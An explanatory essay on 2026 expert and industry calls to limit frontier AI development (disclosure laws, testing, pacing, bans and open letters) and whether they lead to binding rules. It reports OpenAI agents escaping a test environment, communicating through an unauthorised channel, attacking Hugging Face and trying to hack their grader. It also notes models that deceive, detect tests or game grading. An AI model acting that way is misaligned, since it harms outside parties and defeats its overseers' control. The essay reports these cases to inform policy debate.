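# Expert and Industry Support for Limits on AI Development, and Its Effect on Binding Regulation

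## What counts as restraint and what makes a rule binding

Restraint on AI development means any limit on how fast, how far or under what conditions companies build the most capable AI systems, from a duty to publish test results to an outright ban. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies, more than a thousand of their employees and many prominent researchers asked for limits of some kind, while the US president resisted new rules and Congress passed none. Industries more often fight rules that governments propose. To judge this case, one needs to know which limits people asked for and what would make them legally binding.

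### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI is the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The line moves: OpenAI's GPT-4 marked it in March 2023 and has long since fallen behind it. Only a few companies work there. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty puts the United States and China well ahead of all other countries. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe.)

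The staff of these companies usually encounter new risks first. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for Progress, note that developers appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. During that time, outsiders can examine a model only if its developer gives them access. But insiders can also be slow to notice a problem. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

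The people best placed to see the dangers of AI also earn their living from it, so their warnings are informative but hard to take at face value. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who assesses an AI company from within, with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators.

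### From disclosure to a ban

Someone who "supports regulation" of AI may mean any of at least seven things. The mildest is a duty to publish safety information, which doesn't by itself stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists three state laws of this kind that Anthropic backed: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Under such laws, developers disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and report critical incidents.

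Required testing goes further. Under the proposal that Anthropic published with the June essay, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. This cutoff is a coverage threshold, the level of computing power, revenue or research spending above which a rule applies to a developer. A high threshold exempts small companies, but setting it too high would exempt nearly all developers.

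Testing is of limited use if nobody can act on a bad result, so the same proposal would give government the power to block a model. Amodei bases this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which does not let an aircraft fly if it fails its safety tests. He would limit the power to the four listed risks and add protections against political favouritism.

A speed limit applies earlier, while developers are still building. It targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones, which then speed up the next round. Amodei calls the general aim pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In November 2026 he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own, according to a Reuters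 report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes hold. On that assumption, 14-day waits add at most 12 weeks in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days add 12 to 18 months.

A ceiling on capability would set a level that no developer may exceed. MIRI's draft treaty between the United States and China, for example, would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and place runs above 10^22 under inspection. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the ceiling is on computing power because nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late. Computing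 power is only a stand-in for capability, and better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so the draft also restricts research. The proposal is severe, since by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, with more than ten times the permitted amount.

A pause stops some activity for a time or until a condition holds. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) sets no end date. Work could resume only after Congress passed laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release. Companies could meanwhile keep training models in their existing data centers.

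A ban is the strongest form of restraint. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. The term ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, but the definition in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is wider. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the wider definition, the ban might therefore cover a product already on sale. A ban on superintelligence in the ordinary sense could leave every existing model alone and so would constrain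 present work far less than MIRI's ceiling. The order from weak to strong is therefore rough, since definitions and thresholds can change it.

This looseness has consequences in politics, as the data center bill shows. One of the findings at the start of the bill is that the heads of the major AI companies have called for "regulation and reasonable pauses". The quotations beneath it are more guarded. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei favors trying to slow down if other countries also slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the leading developers needed some coordination. In the words quoted, none of the three asks for a halt to data centers.

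### Duty, enforcer, penalty

A binding rule is a requirement in law or regulation that an authority can enforce with penalties or orders. On paper, the Sanders and Casar proposal would create such a rule. It would ban any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence, and a new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban. Individuals who broke it would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

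A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no authority can enforce as law, so no regulator can take a company to court merely for changing its mind. Examples include Anthropic's 14-day wait and several older promises cited by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if their systems outgrew their ability to operate them safely, and Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023. Sanders complains that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its words. The argument for such promises is that companies can make them sooner than legislators can pass laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei, who argues that companies should therefore set standards together while legislators work.

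A bill can become law without imposing any new duty on AI developers. One example is the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two other members of Congress introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, but companies would be free to ignore them, as Common Dreams reported.

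Four kinds of document recur in this debate, and they differ in force. A bill is only a proposal. In the United States it becomes law when both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Most bills fail, both there and in Britain, where the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced one that would ban superintelligence and punish violations with fines and prison terms. His is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law because it lacks government backing and parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

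A statute binds those it covers until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. US states can pass their own statutes, but Congress can override them with a federal law on the same subject (federal pre-emption). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only through powers that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and the next president can revoke it.

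"Accord" is the loosest of the words, since it may mean promises between companies and a government or a treaty between states. The name of the 2026 White House accord therefore does not show whether it binds anyone. Even a treaty usually needs domestic law to constrain a company. MIRI's draft would require each country to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions, and would let a country withdraw on 12 months' notice.

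### Three open letters, 2023 to 2025

Public appeals for restraint began well before the companies' own requests of 2026. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if companies did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed at the start, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000.

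Few signatories of the 2023 pause letter worked at the leading AI companies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). The industry did not pause, and Amodei still thinks a pause then would have been a mistake. In his September 2026 essay, he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, so the extra time would have helped little. Sanders's data center bill quotes the letter at length in its findings.

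Two months later, on May 30, 2023, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a 22-word sentence stating that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. This time company heads Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Meta's leaders did not, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

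The sentence deliberately didn't request any particular rule. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. This left legislators with nothing specific to enact, which makes the statement's effect on law very hard to trace. Altman personally went further that month, telling a Senate subcommittee that advanced AI warranted government intervention and expressing support for licences for the makers of the largest models. In 2026, Amodei recalled that most policymakers and companies had been hard to persuade of anything beyond a hands-off approach at the time.

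The third appeal came on October 22, 2025, again from the Future of Life Institute. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The signatories listed in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), range from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and include five Nobel laureates. By August 2026, 134,015 people had signed. The signatories did not agree on what to call their demand. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

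Harrison Dupré pointed out in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that Altman, Amodei and Musk were missing from the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an exchange about the text. Critics such as the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that it didn't explain how a prohibition would work, and the writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can prompt others to work out the details. Some detail did follow. MIRI published its draft treaty the next month, Sanders's staff quoted the statement in the data center bill, and by the autumn of 2026 legislators in Washington and London had proposed bans on superintelligence. The dates don't prove that the statement caused any of this, and neither ban has become law.

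The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only one of the three appeals, the one that asked for no specific limit. That partly changed in 2026, when Amodei published proposals with numbers in them and more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Legislators may cite such support as evidence, or find that a bill meets less opposition. Companies may supply the text of the rule themselves, which raises the worry of regulatory capture, where rules are shaped to serve the regulated firms, often by burdening their competitors. The support may also be empty talk unless it comes with a costly signal, an act that is believable evidence of intent because an insincere party would be unwilling to do it. Does support from the people who build a technology make binding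 rules on it more likely, and if so, by which of these routes?

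## What researchers and companies have asked for, and the reasons they give

More insiders signed the July 2026 employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, than any other appeal for limits on AI, though it asks for less than most. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, which could push capabilities beyond anyone's understanding or control, and that society might then need more time. It also argues that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and that nobody has the means to slow them all together, so work on those means should begin before they are needed.

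The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of names visible from each company on July 28 by its headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% of the three together. This is a poor measure of opinion inside the companies, since people who didn't sign may not have got round to it. But the signatories include senior leaders, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

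Mowshowitz attributes the broad support to careful wording. The drafters separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, preferred "pacing" to "pause", and did not spell out how bad things might get. This let people with quite different views sign the same sentence, and their personal comments suggest they did. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. Dean Ball, who criticized the 2025 superintelligence statement, has since joined OpenAI and signed this one. He does not know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

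A senator could fairly cite the letter to support research funding or talks with other governments, but citing it to support a bill that orders a slowdown would go beyond what Ball, for one, agreed to.

### From testing to a speed limit

Amodei asked for progressively more in his three essays of 2026. In June he explained why he had not asked for much before. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary rules, where requirements of little value could take up 95% of the compliance effort. The company therefore backed disclosure laws first. By June Amodei thought the evidence had changed, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide.

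In June, Amodei asked for required testing and a government power to block models that fail. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the duties in the accompanying proposal. Developers above a certain size would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, and report serious security incidents to the responsible agency within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei expected stricter rules might follow if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, but he didn't want to write them yet.

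The blocking power described in the June essay applies to a model's release. This leaves a gap because developers use models internally before releasing them, so a model that fails its test may already have helped build its successor.

In September, Amodei proposed three steps to address the speed of AI development. One is for companies to admit embedded evaluators, who would examine training as well as finished models and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Their main use would be to verify promises to slow down, since a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise that nobody can check. The Indian Express quotes him saying that evaluators can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

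Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

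Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), offers what he calls an early outline of a law with five principles. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them. Developers would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and government could block unsafe ones. Embedded evaluators would become a legal requirement. A powerful new model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it could help develop a more advanced one. Companies would have to meet set safety standards before advancing their models further.

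This closes much of the gap in the June proposal. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the authority to block would cover training as well as release. The waiting period applies to the internal use that a release test misses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei told readers even a limited delay would stop a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

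Amodei's November essay commits him most firmly on federal pre-emption and liability, because any future bill can be checked against what he says about them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages. Amodei wants a federal law to serve mainly as "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas. He also holds that obeying the new law should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

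He still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology's benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### A yardstick without a limit

OpenAI's leaders have mostly asked for agreement among developers. On September 6, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026). He already favoured voluntary slowdowns until companies had common safety standards, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe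 limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

On November 22, Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the programs that now read a model's step-by-step reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

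A model reads a test text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A log-perplexity of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model's uncertainty is on average equal to that of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2.0, which is better because lower values mean less uncertainty.

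The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI disclosed scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw powerful new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He has not proposed that range as the limit.

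A limit based on perplexity would account for better algorithms, which a ceiling on computing power like the one in MIRI's draft treaty does not. Perplexity also stays usable for longer than tests of particular tasks, which models soon master.

A limit on perplexity would make a poor rule by itself. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The models' large improvement over that period came from later stages of training, especially teaching them to reason step by step, so such a limit would have missed nearly all of it. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and wants other measurements used alongside perplexity.

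Comparing companies is also difficult, because scores depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot inspect. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model. That score can be compared with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data and both companies divide text in the same way. For other developers, Suleyman suggests measuring per byte of text instead of per token. He fully supports OpenAI's disclosures and wants better coordination on pacing, but he has set no limit either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also cites Google DeepMind researchers, who caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

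Altman endorsed the November 22 proposal, calling it OpenAI's most important publication "in awhile", according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Eight days later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay in which OpenAI proposes "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

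Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, but Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be uncontrollable if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, a limit would be justified even after the technical work had succeeded. In practice, OpenAI's proposal is weaker than Amodei's, since he would put his limits into law. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman name no first limit, no one to verify it and no penalty, and give governments no specific role. Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

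Other company heads have said less. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk replied to the September essay, "Dario is right". He then said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would not restrict the internal use that worries Amodei most. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Hassabis expressed support too, according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

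The main requests compare as follows. Only Amodei's June and November proposals would create binding rules for all developers of a certain kind.

| Who asks (2026) | For what | Binding on whom | Enforced by whom | Starting when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Required testing and power to block release | Developers above a size threshold | Government, using authorised testers | When enacted |
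| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Government support for tools to slow AI | Nobody | Nobody | No slowdown requested yet |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators, common limits, international coordination | Anthropic by its own promise; others if they agree or governments require it | Evaluators check compliance; penalties would need a law | Evaluators at Anthropic at once; the rest when agreed |
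| Amodei, November | Five principles, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Frontier developers | Government | When enacted |
| Pachocki, November 22 (Infobae) | Common limits based partly on perplexity | Developers that agree | Nobody named | No date |
| OpenAI, November 30 | Limits relative to people, and safeguards before each threshold | Developers that agree | Nobody named | No date |

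### Why they want more time

The case for slowing AI development starts from AI's growing role in AI research. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes how the company is delegating more and more of its development work to AI systems, which speeds it up. If this trend goes far enough, an AI system would design its own successor without people. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

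The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI models wrote 80% of the company's code. This doesn't mean research progressed eight times as fast, since code is only one part of research and more of it is not always better. Stronger evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. OpenAI's progress also sped up sharply in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. Both companies report acceleration, but it is less certain how much of it AI has caused across the industry.

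Faster AI progress would be less worrying if safety research sped up equally. Pachocki expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not enough. His reasoning draws on mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as soon as 2027, because simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. He also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematics but is not convinced that lower perplexity caused the jump, since many other things were improving at the same time.

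METR's investigation, as reported by Exame, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's escaped agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. Amodei stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded them.

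The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but the forecast is Amodei's personal judgment. A sceptic could reply that the remedy is better containment, which doesn't obviously require slower progress everywhere. Amodei answers that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

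A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals, whose models remain as dangerous as before. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. A common rule would remove the disadvantage of acting alone. The signatories of the employee letter make the same argument about countries.

Amodei hopes competition can also lead to a "race to the top," in which good safety practices spread because companies want to hire talented people. When candidates choose Anthropic over a rival because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the rival why, and the rival often becomes more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's safety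 practices woefully inadequate, so rivals would copy its speed along with its weak precautions.

The remaining argument is that alignment research would benefit from more time now. Amodei compares studying alignment on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act on their own and deceive people, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

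This is a reasonable answer to people who ask why Amodei opposed the 2023 pause. But next year's models will presumably teach researchers still more, so the same argument could justify waiting again. Someone has to decide when the danger of waiting outweighs the value of having more advanced models to study, and Amodei's answer depends on his estimate of how close the critical level is. Even if there are six more generations of models, as Häggström assumes, the proposed delays would add up to only the lower part of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

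### Those who want more

Many researchers think that these requests fall short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that Amodei's waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that scientists don't know how to reliably predict what a model might do, so a dangerous model could pass a test and be approved. This is a serious difficulty for both the June and the November proposals, which depend on testers recognising unsafe models. The foundation's own proposal, published in July, is to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. The foundation does not expect people to prevent superintelligence altogether.

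Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Alberto credits the resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream just before Amodei published his September essay. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

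Both people gave up well-paid jobs by leaving, so their warnings carry more weight than a signature. But they are only two people, and they cannot speak for colleagues who stayed.

Bengio wants more staff to follow them, as he argues in his October essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). This advice is in tension with the employee letter, which has influence because its signatories work at the companies. If the most worried among them left, they could speak more freely, but the companies would lose the people most likely to object from within.

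Other senior researchers have given warnings without proposing a particular law. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry is that training rewards models more for high scores than for real help, so they learn to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Russell's reading of the 2025 superintelligence statement is closer to a rule because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Amodei's outline moves in that direction but allows development to continue in the meantime.

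### Those who doubt the danger or the remedy

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case against drastic limits and predates the events of 2026. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Each moves at its own speed, and because adoption is slow, Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

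From this they conclude that policy should aim to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks, and to reduce uncertainty about the risks. They argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The main harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A rule that kept the strongest models in the hands of a few approved companies might worsen that inequality.

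Recent rapid progress in AI methods does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because their forecast is mainly about adoption. Hospitals and courts don't reorganise within a month of a better model's release. The July incident is harder to reconcile with the argument, because the agents did their damage while OpenAI was running them in its own tests, and the damage didn't depend on wider adoption. If a model can be dangerous inside the company that builds it, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that this was an ordinary security failure, which ordinary engineering can fix.

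Much of the disagreement seems to come from different expectations of this kind. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that sincere disputes about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to progress and what they expect it to be able to do. His own views fit this pattern. He was already worried about AI before the Hugging Face break-in, and he supported preparing for a slowdown but opposed forcing one, because he thought that was premature and the available tools were poor. The break-in led him to judge that the industry was at or near a critical point and that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and repair its models.

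Another objection is that a slowdown would let someone else take the lead. Trump responded to the September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, while China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. These responses conflict over which country would lose from Amodei's plan. He tries to address the American worry with export controls on chips, but these can only strengthen the Chinese suspicion, and the third step of his plan needs China's cooperation.

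*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a different objection, about who would be in charge. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and says that regulation can change what the market rewards. But he doesn't think the industry should police itself, especially not under the guidance of the company currently in the lead. This objection applies more to OpenAI's proposal than to Amodei's November essay, because Altman and Brockman leave the standards to an agreement among developers, while Amodei would give government the final say.

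The essays put positions on record that legislators can quote. A senator who proposes a 60-day waiting period, or a federal law that leaves states free to go further, can now say that Anthropic's chief executive asked for it. It is unclear whether he means it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa read Anthropic's June report, in which the company floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, and told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Supporting a principle also doesn't commit a company to any particular bill. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic states in its own stock market filing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, admires the November essay but distrusts the company's lobbying. He proposes a test, not yet carried out, in which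 someone writes the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

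## Why a company might ask to be regulated

Whether Anthropic or any other developer would back a strong bill depends partly on what it stands to gain. Economists and political scientists offer three main reasons why a company might ask for rules that bind it. It may want to slow down but be unable to do so without falling behind, unless its rivals slow down too. It may expect the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. Or it may think that rules are coming anyway and prefer mild ones. One company can have all of these motives at once, but each would lead to different behaviour and different laws.

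### The racing game

Under the collective action explanation, companies that ask to be regulated largely mean what they say. In a collective action problem, everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each party expects to gain by not cooperating. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) reports that Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors described competition over AI safety this way. Each lab may also think it is more careful than its rivals, which gives even a worried lab a reason to keep developing AI.

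The problem is like a game in which two labs, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. The numbers are invented and stand for how good each outcome is for a lab, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 2, though both would get 3 if both slowed. Warning them about the danger doesn't help, because the payoffs already account for it. Promising to slow doesn't help either, since a lab gains 1 by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own. Felstead cites the 2023 pause letter as an example. No lab paused, and none could be confident that the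 others would.

If the government fines any lab that races an amount *f*, racing alone now brings a lab 4 − *f*, and racing together brings each lab 2 − *f*. If the other lab slows, slowing brings 3, which is better than racing when the fine is above 1. If the other lab races, slowing brings 0, which is better than racing when the fine is above 2. A fine above 2 therefore makes slowing the best choice whatever the other lab does.

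With a fine *f* between 1 and 2, mutual slowing can hold because neither lab gains by breaking it. Mutual racing can hold too, so the result depends on what each lab expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will slow with probability *p*. Slowing then gives A an average of 3*p* and racing gives it 2 + 2*p* − *f*, so slowing is better when *p* is more than 2 − *f*. A must be more than 80% sure that B will slow if the fine is 1.2, but only a little over 20% sure if it is 1.8.

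This is one reason to combine penalties with embedded evaluators, as Amodei's November outline does. Evaluators can raise *p*, and they also make violations more likely to be detected. If the government catches only half of all violations, the average fine is half the stated fine, so the stated fine has to exceed 4 to make slowing the best choice in every case.

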